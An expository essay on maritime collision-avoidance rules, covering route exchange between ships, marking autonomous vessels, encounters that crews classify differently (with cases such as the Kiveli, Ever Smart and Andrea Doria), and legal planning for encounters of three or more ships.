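The 2006 case shows most clearly why the rules should remain the default. According to the notice, the ships would have passed clear despite the mistaken identity if the agreed manoeuvre had complied with the COLREGs. When two crews agree to do what the rules already require, a lost or misdirected message changes little, because both would have done it anyway. An agreement to depart from the rules is safe only if the right ship receives it, its crew understand it, and they carry it out. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about one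 such agreement in seven fails, and one crew then follows the agreement while the other follows the rules.

Accidents also happen when crews don't communicate. A 2003 study by Liu and Wu of 100 collision reports from six countries, cited in *Service Description* (Billesø, 2015), found that communication problems were among the most prominent causes. Most often, crews failed to communicate or misinterpreted information, and Liu and Wu blamed navigators' reluctance to exchange information. In the *Fu Shan Hai* case, the investigators thought that the master should have called *Gdynia*. Calling to ask whether the other crew have seen you, or to tell them that you are making the turn the rules require, is much less risky than negotiating an exception. The UK notice accepts that officers will sometimes use VHF, for example in pilotage waters, as long as they still follow the COLREGs as far as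 possible. In American waters, officers on power-driven vessels of 20 metres or more must transmit their intentions by radio when necessary.

### Sending the planned route

Route exchange lets nearby ships see a ship's plans without a conversation. Every ship has to plan its voyage from berth to berth before it leaves, but the plan normally stays in the ship's own navigation system. With route exchange, that system sends the ship's next waypoints to nearby ships, which can display them on their electronic chart systems (ECDIS).

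Knowing another ship's planned route can greatly improve on a forecast based on AIS. In the earlier example, the other ship is 3 miles east and 4 miles north of own ship, heading west at 9 knots while own ship heads north at 12. A forecast from their current courses and speeds gives a DCPA of zero in 20 minutes. But suppose the other ship plans to turn north in ten minutes and keep the same speed. When it turns, it will be 1.5 miles east of own ship's track and 2 miles ahead. Own ship will overtake it 40 minutes later, at a distance of 1.5 miles.

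Billesø describes the route-sharing system built for ACCSEAS, a research project in the North Sea region. By default, a ship sent part of its route every six minutes. It also sent an update immediately if the crew changed the route or if the expected arrival at the next waypoint shifted by more than a set amount, such as ten minutes. The route gradually faded from other ships' screens unless a new message restored it. Earlier projects had sent routes by AIS, but delivery was too unreliable, so ACCSEAS used an internet-based messaging service.

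The project tested the system in a simulator at Chalmers University in Gothenburg in the autumn of 2014. According to Porathe, the participants were 11 British, Swedish and Danish professionals: bridge officers, pilots, harbour masters and operators of vessel traffic services (VTS), which monitor shipping from the shore. All had experience of complex traffic in the Humber Estuary, where the scenarios were set. The nine who answered a survey all rated the concept good or very good, and gave it an average acceptance score of 3.7 out of 5. One participant said that after six hours with the system he found it annoying *not* to see other ships' intentions.

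These are opinions, and the study didn't measure efficiency or effectiveness, so it can't show that route exchange prevents collisions. The participants' criticisms are more informative. Pilots said that tankers usually arrive in the Humber with careful plans, but that the plans of many general cargo ships stop at the pilot station or continue to the berth through a few haphazard waypoints. The system also predicted positions from planned speeds, although ships often go faster than planned and then wait. The project therefore recommended using the current speed for the next eight waypoints, unless one was a critical point such as a lock. A later demonstration with the ferry *Pride of Hull* and the Humber traffic service showed that routes could be sent between ship and shore over a slow connection.

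Crews who can see each other's intended routes may also start using them to negotiate. *Communicating intended routes in ECDIS* (Porathe, Lützhöft and Praetorius, 2013) describes a simulator study that looked for unintended consequences. Bridge crews began dragging their waypoints across the chart to negotiate crossings in advance. The researchers hadn't anticipated this. They compared it to making agreements over VHF and left open how it fits with the COLREGs.

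Dragging a waypoint avoids some of the dangers of voice, because accents can't cause confusion and the line shows exactly where the ship proposes to go. But the receiving crew see the same line whether the sender has settled on a course or is only proposing one, and the sender gets no reply to confirm that anybody has looked. The whistle signals for overtaking in a narrow channel are cruder but include an answer. Dragging also takes time. In the ACCSEAS simulations, a first-time user needed 50 seconds to move a waypoint to show the stand-on vessel that he would pass astern. Ships A and B would get 0.3 miles closer in that time, which hardly matters when they are seven miles apart. The participants agreed that nobody should use the system to avoid a collision at close quarters.

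### Trials on European rivers

Inland shipping is now testing the idea on a larger scale, because many river vessels have a track pilot, a device that steers along a digitally stored line. The vessel can therefore transmit its planned position over the next few minutes. Rijkswaterstaat (2022), the Dutch waterways agency, expected about 600 track pilots to be in use by the end of that year. The agency's *Kwantificatie brandstofbesparing trackpilots* now puts the figure at about 1,900 ships and finds that ships with track pilots use 4.8 per cent less fuel on average. Sending a route mainly helps others, but the fuel saving gives skippers a reason to buy the equipment even if nobody nearby can yet read their routes.

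For the 2022 study, the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN put six experienced skippers in simulators, in two groups of three. Each group sailed eight scenarios on the River Waal and in Rotterdam. In five of them, one group could see the planned routes of the surrounding traffic and the other could not. Skippers who could see the routes rated them, on average, 5.7 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.6 for their benefit to safety. The usefulness rating reached 7 in fog, where the skippers could see least for themselves, and fell to 4 in dense traffic, because overlapping lines cluttered the display. Skippers with the routes on screen also tended to anticipate encounters earlier and used the radio less. In one scenario, they resolved a possible conflict less than a minute before meeting, without speaking over VHF radio.

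The same simulations also produced new kinds of error. Some skippers changed their routes shortly before meeting other traffic, after the others had planned around the earlier version. Some assumed that the other ship would respond to the route they had sent, so each could wait for the other until it was too late. The track pilots sometimes strayed from the transmitted line, and skippers were slow to notice. The observers also suspected that shared routes made skippers more willing to break priority rules, perhaps because they felt safer. With only three skippers in each group, the study was too small to estimate how often such errors happen.

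Later work has concentrated on getting different manufacturers' equipment to communicate. In *Can ships talk?*, Potgraven (2025) announced a large experiment for the second half of 2025 in which systems from different suppliers would share routes. In 2026 an inland vessel left its quay, sailed through traffic in the port of Rotterdam and docked autonomously as part of the European project MAGPIE. CINEA, an EU agency, reports that a skipper stayed on board, could intervene and kept overall responsibility. According to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*, one of the partners' commercial products can already display other vessels' intentions and will later detect collisions. The demonstration shows that the equipment can work in a busy port, but a single voyage with a skipper on board provides little evidence of how unrelated parties'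 systems behave together.

### False, stale and unread plans

A shared route that a ship is not following can mislead other crews more than having no route at all, because they may stop watching for other moves the ship could make. A Humber pilot in the ACCSEAS study said that "having no data is better than having the wrong data". His group wanted ships to stop sending a route once they had strayed a set distance from it for a set time. They thought ships could keep sending it during small departures, such as overtaking, because the reason would be obvious to others.

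Rijkswaterstaat's *Definition study on Intention sharing* (2024) proposes a protocol for inland vessels to share their planned routes. Each message lists waypoints, with the ship's heading and expected time at each. The waypoints cover at most ten minutes, and straight lines drawn between them should never be more than 5 metres from the planned track. The ship sends an update at least every minute and immediately after any change. Receivers reject a route that is more than two minutes old, and the ship sends a separate message to cancel a plan it has dropped.

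Each route also has a label showing its source and reliability. Reliability is "very high" if a track pilot controls both rudder and throttle and is following the track, and "high" if it controls only the rudder. It is "low" if the track pilot is still far from the track, or if the route is a projection along the usual shipping lane. Such labels would have helped on the Humber, where haphazard plans looked the same on screen as careful ones.

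The ten-minute limit suits rivers, where skippers keep adjusting to local conditions. It would be too short for the open sea, where most large ships should already have turned 12 minutes before the closest approach. A longer horizon gives more warning but also more time for the plan to change.

Deliberately false routes are harder to deal with than outdated ones. Someone could invent a ship's route or replace a real one, and AIS has no authentication to prevent it. The Dutch proposal therefore calls for a way to verify that a route is genuine. It relies on AIS for nearby ships, alongside an internet hub that requires a login. AIS already has a message type for routes, but ships rarely use it, and it lacks a time for each waypoint.

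Even a genuine, current route may go unread. The protocol only broadcasts, so senders get no acknowledgement, and the document warns them never to assume that others have received their plans. A vessel could one day announce that it can receive routes, but its skipper might still not be looking. Small craft without equipment would send nothing. The MARIN skippers expected this mixture to cause confusion, because they would have to match the vessels they saw outside with those on the screen. Apps could show ships' routes to people in small boats, helping them keep clear, but the ships' crews would still not know the boats' plans.

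### Whether an agreed plan may override the rules

Some proposed systems go beyond broadcasting and let the parties reach an agreement. In the MONALISA project, a ship and a shore centre could send amended routes back and forth until both accepted or rejected the voyage plan. *Collision Avoidance for autonomous ships (MASS)* (2022) argues that the safety of autonomous navigation depends crucially on assumptions about other ships' routes, and suggests that route exchange and "moving havens" could help. A moving haven is an area of water that moves along a ship's planned route. The ship undertakes to stay inside it, so a planner can keep different ships' havens apart.

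There is a good case for letting such agreements replace the standard roles. Two crews who can see each other's full routes may find a way to pass that delays both of them less. American inland law already permits something similar, since its rule for head-on meetings begins "Unless otherwise agreed". On the Great Lakes and certain rivers, a power-driven vessel travelling downstream with the current has the right of way and proposes how to pass. Both masters therefore know who should speak first and what counts as an answer, which avoids the uncertainty of a dragged waypoint.

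The international rules leave much less room for agreements. Rule 8(a) requires any action to avoid a collision to comply with the steering rules, and the end-on rule has no exception for agreements. The route of the ship with the planned turn north shows that it will pass a mile and a half clear, but for the next ten minutes its bearing from own ship stays steady while the range falls. On the UK Supreme Court's reading, a steady bearing establishes a risk of collision whatever the other evidence. Own ship has the other vessel to starboard, so it must keep out of the way, even though the plan makes this unnecessary.

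Porathe sees route exchange as a way for ships to coordinate their voyages well in advance, so that they never get into a close-quarters situation in which they need the COLREGs. Before a risk of collision exists, either ship is free to change course, so an agreement relieves neither of a duty. This is the most convincing use of route exchange at sea, though the COLREGs don't specify the distance at which the risk begins. If the ships are still closing on a steady bearing when they come near each other, the standard roles should override any agreement, because they still work when a message is late or false, or when one ship has no route-exchange equipment.

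### Whether to mark autonomous ships

Lights already show whether a vessel is towing, fishing or unable to manoeuvre, so a light could also show that a computer is steering. Porathe proposes a purple masthead light, visible all round, and an "A" beside the ship's AIS symbol. He chose purple because no other signal uses it. Rule 20 allows extra lights at night only if they can't be mistaken for the prescribed ones, don't impair them and don't interfere with the lookout. Marine Link favours amending the COLREGs to provide special lights, shapes and sounds, and an AIS designation.

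The main argument for marking autonomous ships is that nearby crews could adjust their expectations. A computer may see further ahead than a human navigator and turn for reasons those crews can't guess. If autonomous ships always followed the COLREGs, crews could rely on them to do so more than they can rely on human masters, who sometimes break the rules. But Porathe himself points out that an autonomous ship's sensors may not judge "restricted visibility" as a person would, so the ship might apply the fog rule while the other crew still expects it to stand on. The crew couldn't tell this from an "A" on their screen, so he also wants the ship to publish a live chart showing its intended route and the vessels it has detected.

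Opponents can argue that people would take advantage of a ship that they expect to avoid them. Suppose the master of a ship that must give way considers holding his course and relying on an autonomous ship to dodge. If a collision would be a thousand times as bad for him as the detour, holding course is worth the risk only if he thinks the other ship is more than 99.9 per cent likely to dodge. Few masters would be so confident in an unfamiliar machine. The temptation would grow as autonomous ships built up a good safety record, and it would be greatest with ships that always give way. The possible rise in violations of priority rules in the MARIN simulator suggests that skippers take more risks when they expect others to plan around them, although those others were not autonomous.

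In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) tested how a label changes behaviour. They gave people the same six encounters and varied only whether the other vessel was labelled manned, unmanned or of unknown status. They collected 110 questionnaires, 73 from naval academy students, and then ran similar cases on a simulator with 33 participants. On the simulator, participants tended to leave more room for unmanned and unknown vessels than for manned ones, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Participants' stated confidence in autonomous ships didn't measurably affect what they did.

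The result does not support the fear of exploitation, at least at first meeting. It can't settle the question, because the researchers explained the relevant rule just before each case, most participants were cadets or naval officers, and none had years of experience with ships that reliably get out of the way. Conceição and colleagues conclude that vessels need a precise means of identification, partly because participants reacted so clearly to ships of unknown status. But their findings also suggest a drawback to identification. Giving extra room is harmless when the human crew have to give way. If they are supposed to stand on, but turn aside early because the other ship shows a purple light, they may undo the manoeuvre its computer has just begun.

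## Encounters that two vessels can read differently

Two crews can both try to follow the COLREGs and still collide if they disagree about what kind of encounter they are in. One master may think the ships are meeting head-on and expect both to turn, while the other thinks they are crossing and holds his course. Duties change at four boundaries: between head-on and crossing, between crossing and overtaking, between ships in sight of each other and ships hidden by fog, and between open water and a narrow channel. Near any of these boundaries, the two crews may have different evidence.

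### Head-on or crossing

Under Rule 14, a crew must assume they are meeting another ship head-on, on opposite or nearly opposite courses, if they see it "ahead or nearly ahead" and, at night, would see its masthead lights nearly in line, both its sidelights, or both signs. The rule doesn't say how many degrees "nearly" allows. Giving judgment in the English Court of Appeal in *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited*, Foxton (2026) cited a textbook that finds most authority for a limit of 5 or 6 degrees, both for the direction of the other ship and for the difference between the courses. Older cases allowed about 11 degrees. The textbook accepts errors of that size as reasonable on some vessels, since neither the human eye nor the usual equipment on tugs and fishing boats measures bearings very accurately.

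If a programmer replaces "nearly" with a fixed angle, two ships can classify the same encounter differently. Suppose another pair of ships is six miles apart. Ship A heads due north at 15 knots, with ship B 8° to starboard of its bow. B heads 204° at about 7.6 knots, with A 16° to port of its bow. They are on a steady bearing and will collide in about 16 minutes. If both ships use a program that treats anything within 10° of the bow as head-on, A's program classifies the encounter as head-on, while B's classifies it as a crossing in which B stands on.

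The angles differ because the ships' speeds differ. On a collision course, the two ships' speeds at right angles to the line between them must be equal, or the bearing would change. Here those speeds are 15 × sin 8° and 7.6 × sin 16°, both about 2.1 knots. The other ship therefore appears further off the bow from the slower ship than from the faster one.

B's program is right, because the courses are 24° from opposite, far more than the textbook's limit. A is the give-way vessel in a crossing. But A's mistake does no harm if it turns to starboard, which is also the usual way to give way to a ship on the starboard bow. The table shows how far apart the ships pass, in miles, if they act at once:

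| | B holds | B turns 22° to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns 30° to starboard** | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| **A holds** | 0 | 0.7 |
| **A turns 10° to port** | 0.7 | 0 |

In the top row, the ships pass port side to port side whether or not B turns too. A's misreading could still lead it to turn too little, because it expects B to turn. If both ships turned 10° to starboard, they would pass about a mile apart, but if A made that turn and B stood on, the distance would be only 0.7 miles.

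The bottom row is more dangerous. Suppose A's officer sees B to starboard, expects the ships to pass starboard to starboard, and turns 10° to port to leave more room. If B holds its course, they do pass that way, 0.7 miles apart. If B turns 22° to starboard at the same time, the two turns cancel out and the ships are on a collision course again. B's turn would be correct in a head-on meeting, and B's officer may also make it in a crossing if he concludes that A isn't giving way. Quadrant Chambers' *Avoiding a Head-On Collision* (2025) notes that the leading commentaries warn of one ship turning to starboard and the other to port when ships meet head-on or cross at a fine angle.

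### The *Kiveli* and the *Afina I*

The bulk carriers *Kiveli* and *Afina I* collided in this way off southern Greece on 13 March 2021. Twenty-two minutes earlier they had been 8.7 miles apart, on courses 7° from opposite. *Afina I* was 2.1° to port of *Kiveli*'s bow, and *Kiveli* was 4.9° to starboard of *Afina I*'s. *Kiveli*'s owners later argued that the ships were crossing, which would have made *Kiveli* the stand-on vessel. But *Kiveli* didn't hold its course. It made small turns to port and then, two minutes before the collision, turned hard to port while *Afina I* was turning to starboard. *Kiveli*'s bow struck *Afina I*'s side at about a right angle.

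The trial judge held that the ships were meeting head-on and put 80 per cent of the blame on *Kiveli*. *Afina I* bore the other 20 per cent for turning late and not using its whistle. He would have divided the blame the same way if the ships had been crossing, because *Kiveli* should then have held its course at first and turned to starboard once *Afina I* failed to give way. The crews' duties differed between the head-on and crossing rules, but a turn to port was wrong under both.

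On appeal, *Kiveli*'s owners argued that a ship is "nearly ahead" only within 3° of the bow, because a sidelight may remain visible up to 3° past dead ahead. *A critique of The Kiveli judgment* (Thornton, 2025) had also argued for a narrow reading, based on the records of the 1972 negotiations. The Court of Appeal rejected the fixed limit because "nearly" is a loose word and the technical rules, which allow a sidelight to cut off anywhere between 1° and 3°, don't give a single number either.

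Even if every crew applied the same exact limit, the crews of *Kiveli* and *Afina I* would have reached different answers, just as A and B do under the 10° test. *Kiveli*'s crew had *Afina I* at 2.1°, inside the proposed limit, while *Afina I*'s crew had *Kiveli* at 4.9°, outside it.

The court also held that masthead lights nearly in line are enough to make a meeting head-on, even if only one sidelight shows, and that once the head-on rule applies, it continues to apply until the risk of collision has passed. Otherwise the rule would lapse as soon as the ships obeyed it, since a turn to starboard hides one of the sidelights.

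### Overtaking and fog

The boundary between crossing and overtaking lies 112.5° from a ship's bow, or 22.5° behind the line straight out from its side. Suppose a fast ship comes up on a slower one from behind, on the slower ship's starboard side. If the fast ship is overtaking, it must keep clear. If it is crossing, the slower ship must keep clear because it has the other ship to starboard. When the fast ship's crew think they are crossing and the slower ship's crew think they are being overtaken, both ships hold their course and speed. On the port side, the same disagreement does no harm, because the fast ship must keep clear under either rule.

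At night, the change from sidelight to sternlight should mark the boundary, but an annex to the COLREGs quoted by Foxton blurs it by allowing these lights to remain visible up to 5° beyond their proper arcs. The boundary also moves back and forth when a rough sea swings the ship a few degrees either side of its course.

It can be harder to tell whether the rules for ships in sight of one another or the rule for fog applies, because the two crews may be in different weather. Porathe notes that fog often lies in banks, so a ship in clear air may detect by radar another ship hidden inside one. Rule 19, the fog rule, then applies to both ships, because it covers vessels near restricted visibility as well as in it. The crew in clear air may not realise this, and may expect the hidden ship to give way or stand on, although Rule 19 assigns neither role.

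On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* was approaching New York in fog off Nantucket, and the Swedish liner *Stockholm* was coming the other way. The officer in charge of *Stockholm*'s bridge thought visibility was good and was waiting to see the other ship's lights. His radar showed it slightly to port, so he expected to pass port to port and turned to starboard to widen the gap. *Andrea Doria*'s officers had *Stockholm* slightly to starboard on their radar, so they expected to pass starboard to starboard and had already turned a few degrees to port to widen the gap on that side. When the lights came into view, *Andrea Doria* turned hard to port and *Stockholm* hard to starboard. The collision killed 51 people, and *Andrea Doria* sank the next morning.

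The ships were on nearly opposite courses, so each should have had the other on the same side, and at least one crew had probably misread the radar. The owners settled before any court decided which. Both crews were trying to leave more room, but they expected to pass on different sides. Under today's fog rule, crews are to avoid turning to port for a ship ahead of them, which would have ruled out *Andrea Doria*'s turns. According to Porathe, the provision on vessels detected by radar alone dates from 1960 and followed several "radar assisted accidents", of which this collision was the best known.

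### The clauses that settle doubt

Three clauses tell a crew what to assume when they can't classify an encounter:

- **Rule 7(a):** if there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, it does.
- **Rule 13(c):** a vessel in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, and keep clear.
- **Rule 14(c):** a vessel in any doubt about whether it is in a head-on meeting must assume that it is, and turn to starboard.

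Each clause requires a crew in doubt to assume the situation in which they must act. This makes sense because an unnecessary turn usually delays a ship by a few minutes, while two ships that both stand on may collide. If A's officer can't tell whether he is meeting B head-on or crossing its path, Rule 14(c) requires him to turn to starboard, which is right in both cases. Rule 13(c) likewise requires the crew of the fast ship coming up from behind to keep clear if they are unsure whether they are overtaking. The COLREGs have no such clause for a crew unsure whether the fog rule or the narrow channel rule applies.

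The clauses that tell a crew in doubt to assume they are overtaking or meeting head-on help only if the crew know they are in doubt. *Andrea Doria*'s officers expected a safe passing to starboard, so they had no reason to assume a head-on meeting. In the English Channel collision between the ferry *St. Germain* and the bulk carrier *Adarte*, *Adarte*'s pilot was sure that the ferry would cross ahead of him, so he was not in doubt either. A program that assigns every encounter to a single class, as the 10° test does, would have the same problem, because it would never flag an encounter as doubtful.

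One crew also can't see when the other is in doubt. The trial judge in the *Kiveli* case held that if one crew are in doubt about whether a meeting is head-on, both ships must treat it as head-on. *Kiveli*'s owners objected that a crew with no doubt should have this duty only if the meeting really is head-on. The Court of Appeal left the question open. The owners have the better argument if the doubt exists only in one officer's mind, since the other crew can't act on a doubt they can't know about. The judge's reading is easier to defend when the doubt comes from facts that both crews can see, such as masthead lights that are only roughly in line.

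### The *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1*

The *Ever Smart* case concerned the boundary between open water and a narrow channel. Rule 9 requires each vessel following a narrow channel to keep as near to the edge on its starboard side as is safe and practicable. Two ships approaching a bend from opposite directions may appear to be crossing, but they will pass safely if each keeps to its own side. Courts therefore don't apply the crossing rule to them. It was less clear which rule applies just outside the entrance, where one ship is coming out and another is waiting to go in.

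On the clear night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, along a dredged channel 8.5 miles long and less than 400 metres wide. The loaded tanker *Alexandra 1* was waiting outside for the pilot, who was still aboard *Ever Smart*. The ships were in sight of each other for 23 minutes on a bearing that did not appreciably change, and the tanker had *Ever Smart* to starboard.

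Fourteen minutes before the collision, the tanker's master overheard a tug towing a barge, the *Zakheer Bravo*, ask port control on the radio for permission to pass through the pilot area. Port control told it to stay at least a mile astern of the waiting tanker. The master thought port control was speaking to *Ever Smart*, so he expected the container ship to turn to port at the end of the channel and pass behind him. Teare (2022), in *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, notes that this made no sense to the master, but he did not ask for clarification. About five minutes before the collision, he would normally have turned to starboard to line up with the channel, but because of what he thought he had heard, he continued slowly across the entrance.

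*Ever Smart*'s master also misjudged the other ship. His ship spent the last ten minutes on the port side of the channel, which was the wrong side. Before leaving, the pilot warned him about the vessel to port. Teare thought it likely that the master saw the tanker, assumed that they would pass port to port, and stopped watching it. He then increased speed. Two minutes before the collision, the tanker's master realised that *Ever Smart* wasn't turning and put his engines full astern, with little effect. *Ever Smart* hit the tanker at 12.4 knots. Less than a minute later, the tanker's master complained to port control that "you told him to go to my stern". The damage was about 9.3 million dollars for the tanker and 2.5 million for the container ship.

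The courts had to decide whether the crossing rules apply between a ship leaving a narrow channel and another preparing to enter it, and whether they apply only if the give-way vessel is on a steady course. The answers determined whether the tanker had a duty to keep clear. Teare, who tried the case in 2017, held that the crossing rules didn't apply, and put 80 per cent of the liability on *Ever Smart* and 20 per cent on the tanker. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2018.

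The UK Supreme Court reversed both answers in February 2021. Briggs and Hamblen (2021), in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, wrote the judgment. They found no requirement for a steady course. For the channel, they divided the ships near an entrance into three groups:

| What the ship outside is doing | Rule between it and a ship coming out |
|---|---|
| Passing across the entrance on its way elsewhere | Crossing rules |
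| Waiting to enter, whether drifting or moving slowly | Crossing rules |
| "Shaping to enter": on its final approach, adjusting course and speed to arrive on its own starboard side | Narrow channel rule |

A ship on its final approach has to line up with the correct side of the channel, so it may not be free to give way or to hold its course. A waiting ship has no such constraint. *Alexandra 1* could have stopped, or turned to starboard and passed outside the buoy, where the chart showed water at least as deep as in the waiting area.

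In 2022 Teare divided the liability again, 70 per cent to *Ever Smart* and 30 per cent to *Alexandra 1*.

### Visible conduct and private intention

The tanker's owners had proposed a different test, under which the crossing rules would stop applying once a ship was intending and preparing to enter the channel. Briggs and Hamblen rejected it because the outbound crew can't see an intention. For a while, a ship about to enter the channel looks the same as one about to pass across the entrance. But the outbound crew can see, by eye or radar, a ship adjusting its course and speed to reach the correct side, so both crews can work out their duties from the same facts.

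This principle can also prevent a duty from arising when a crew had no fair chance to recognise what the other ship was doing. During the Second World War the *Norefjord* left a crowded anchorage at Halifax, in Canada, on a curving course across the path of the *Alcoa Rambler*. Anchored ships hid its hull until a minute and a half before the collision. The *Alcoa Rambler*'s crew had no chance to take a series of bearings, and the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, held that the crossing rules did not apply. In a later case, the *Contship Success* turned to starboard in 10° steps across the path of a ship that would otherwise have passed safely, and its side then claimed that it had become the stand-on vessel. The judge rejected the claim because the small, late turns had not clearly put it on a new course, and Briggs and Hamblen had no doubt that he was right.

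Disregarding an intention that everybody knows can make sense, even if it may seem artificial. Teare thought it should have been obvious to *Ever Smart*'s crew that the tanker was waiting for a pilot and would therefore eventually enter the channel. But they couldn't tell from this when it would turn. The tanker's master dropped his usual turn after mishearing the radio, and nobody on *Ever Smart* could have known that. Both crews could measure the steady bearing throughout the 23 minutes, whatever either master was planning.

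Lawyers have questioned how the court dealt with earlier cases. In the *Alcoa Rambler* judgment, Lord Wright said that the give-way ship must be able to tell whether the other is "on a course at all". Briggs and Hamblen took him to mean a *crossing* course, which a steady bearing is enough to establish. Jackson finds this unconvincing because Lord Wright expressly distinguished between being on a crossing course and being on a course at all. Every moving ship has a course of some kind, so Lord Wright must have meant a steady one. Jackson still supports the result, since the older decision did not bind the Supreme Court and the remarks were perhaps not essential to that decision. Morley, in *An Alteration of Course?*, likewise calls the test for channels attractive in principle but "difficult to reconcile with the authorities". These objections concern how faithfully the court followed precedent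 and don't weaken its practical point that each crew must be able to see the facts on which their duties depend.

The exception for ships on their final approach is harder to explain, because the narrow channel rule, read literally, covers only vessels already proceeding along the channel. According to Jackson, Teare called the court's test of "compelling necessity" novel when the case came back to him, and looked for what created the necessity. He preferred the explanation that a ship on its final approach no longer poses a risk of collision. Jackson replies that this would make the crossing rule unnecessary, but wouldn't explain why it is necessary to set the rule aside. He thinks the court's own reasoning is closer to the idea that the approaching ship has committed itself to the entrance and lost its freedom to manoeuvre.

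These explanations could lead to different rules applying at the entrance. If *Ever Smart* had met a tanker that was already lining up correctly, a risk of collision could have remained because the container ship would still have been on the wrong side of the channel. The crossing rule might then still apply on Teare's explanation, but on Jackson's the tanker's commitment would displace it. "Shaping to enter" is also a matter of degree. A tanker moving at two knots may take several minutes to show whether it is lining up or still drifting, and until then the outbound crew can't be sure which rule its master is following.

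## Encounters of three or more vessels

The COLREGs assign duties between two vessels at a time. When a third vessel is nearby, a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for the other. The rules put avoiding a collision above both duties, but they don't specify which duty to break if a crew can't meet both.

### A ship that must hold its course and turn

Suppose ship A heads north at 10 knots. Ship C, 4 miles east and 4 miles north of A, heads west at 10 knots, so the two will collide in 24 minutes. A has C to starboard and must give way. Ship B, half a mile east of A and 0.9 miles behind, is overtaking A on a parallel course at 20 knots. B must keep clear of A, and A must stand on.

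A would usually give way to C by turning to starboard. But if A turns 60° to starboard at once, it cuts across B's bow, and they collide in under four minutes. If A never turns, it hits C. A's crew can avoid both collisions by meeting the two duties one after the other. B draws level in about five and a half minutes, so if A holds its course for ten minutes and then makes the same turn, B is already well ahead, and A passes more than a mile and a half astern of C. This works only because B is so fast. At 12 knots, B would need 27 minutes to draw level, and A would hit C before then.

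A slow overtaking like this contributed to a collision in the English Channel on 14 December 2002. According to Austin's *The Tricolor/Kariba/Clary Incident*, the container ship *Kariba* was heading west at 16 knots, at night and in fog, while the car carrier *Tricolor* overtook it at 17.9 knots from half a mile off its starboard quarter. The bulk carrier *Clary* was coming north on a collision course with *Kariba*. *Kariba*'s crew waited for *Clary* to turn, then turned to starboard themselves, by 10° and then another 20°. They knew a ship was overtaking them, but according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, they didn't realise how close it was. *Kariba* struck *Tricolor*'s port side, and *Tricolor* capsized and sank without loss of life.

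In clear weather, *Kariba* would have been the stand-on vessel towards both ships, and in fog no vessel stands on, so its duties did not conflict in quite the way A's do. But the danger was the same, because a turn away from one ship led into another. *Kariba*'s owners relied on the exception in Rule 2 for special circumstances and immediate danger. The trial judge held that three ships reaching a junction of traffic lanes together was not a special circumstance, and the appeals court agreed. A crew therefore can't assume that the ordinary rules stop applying when a third ship is present.

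The appeals court, the Second Circuit, found all three ships at fault. *Tricolor*'s crew had chosen to overtake in fog although they knew that *Kariba* was on a collision course with *Clary*, and the court held that the overtaking rule governs whether to overtake as well as how. On this view, B's crew should slow down if they can see that A will soon need the water beside it. According to the Second Circuit, the trial court later put 63 per cent of the liability on *Kariba*, 20 per cent on *Clary* and 17 per cent on *Tricolor*. In heavier traffic, giving way to one ship may create a conflict with the next, and so on in an unpredictable chain. Porathe gives the example of Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark.

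### The triangle

Three ships can also have circular duties, in which A must give way to B, B to C, and C to A. This happens, for example, when they are evenly spaced around a point, each 4 miles from it and heading straight for it at 12 knots, so that they will all arrive in 20 minutes. Each ship must give way to the neighbour 30° off its starboard bow and stand on for the one 30° off its port bow.

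No ship can turn and hold its course at once, so the crews will break at least three of the six duties whatever they do. Suppose each ship either holds its course or immediately turns 30° to starboard:

| Ships that turn | Smallest passing distance (miles) | Duties broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | All three duties to give way |
| A | 0, because B and C collide | A's duty to stand on; B's and C's to give way |
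| A and B | 1.8 | A's and B's duties to stand on; C's to give way |
| A, B and C | 3.5 | All three duties to stand on |

The three ships pass safely if at least two of them turn. Each crew might therefore hold its course, expecting the other two ships to turn. If all three crews do this, the ships collide, even though each crew's choice would have been safe if the other two had turned.

### Ranking only what the law ranks

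*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for autonomous vessels to resolve encounters of three or more vessels. The method gives each vessel a list of possible trajectories and scores every combination of them. Each vessel gets three scores for every other vessel in the encounter, one for collision, one for its duty to give way and one for its duty to stand on. The duty scores come from existing versions of the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. A score is zero if the vessel complies, even if it does more than the rules require, and becomes more negative as the breach gets worse. The collision score depends on the relative speed of the two vessels when they hit.

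The researchers then rank these concerns in a partial order, which can leave some items unranked against each other. Avoiding collisions ranks above both giving way and standing on. Those two duties are unranked against each other because the COLREGs don't rank them. Avoiding a collision with one vessel also doesn't rank above avoiding one with another.

A program can use this order to derive each vessel's preferences in an encounter between any number of vessels. One plan is at least as good as another if, wherever it scores worse, it also scores better on something ranked higher. In the triangle, if A and B both turn, ship C is safe whether it turns or holds its course. Turning meets its duty to give way but breaks its duty to stand on, and holding course does the reverse. Neither duty outranks the other, so neither plan is better. If only A turns, however, C will hit B unless C turns too.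 Avoiding the collision outranks standing on, so turning is better.

Lercher and colleagues call a combination of plans legal if it is an equilibrium under these preferences, meaning that no vessel can switch to a strictly better plan on its own. In the triangle with two plans per vessel, four of the eight combinations are legal, namely the one in which all three vessels turn and the three in which exactly two do.

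Owners will also have their own aims, such as a short voyage. They may add these below the legal duties, and they may rank or combine duties that the law leaves unranked, but they may not reverse a legal priority. The researchers call this refining the preferences, and prove that it can only remove equilibria. A plan that the law makes strictly worse for a vessel than an alternative is still worse after refinement, so an illegal combination of plans can't become an equilibrium.

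In the triangle, if B's owner ranks giving way above standing on, the outcome in which B alone holds its course disappears. If C's owner then ranks standing on above giving way, the outcome in which all three turn also disappears, leaving two. With the weighted sums that many planners use, changing one weight could instead make a new and possibly illegal outcome the best one. The theorem, however, doesn't guarantee that any equilibrium will survive the refinements.

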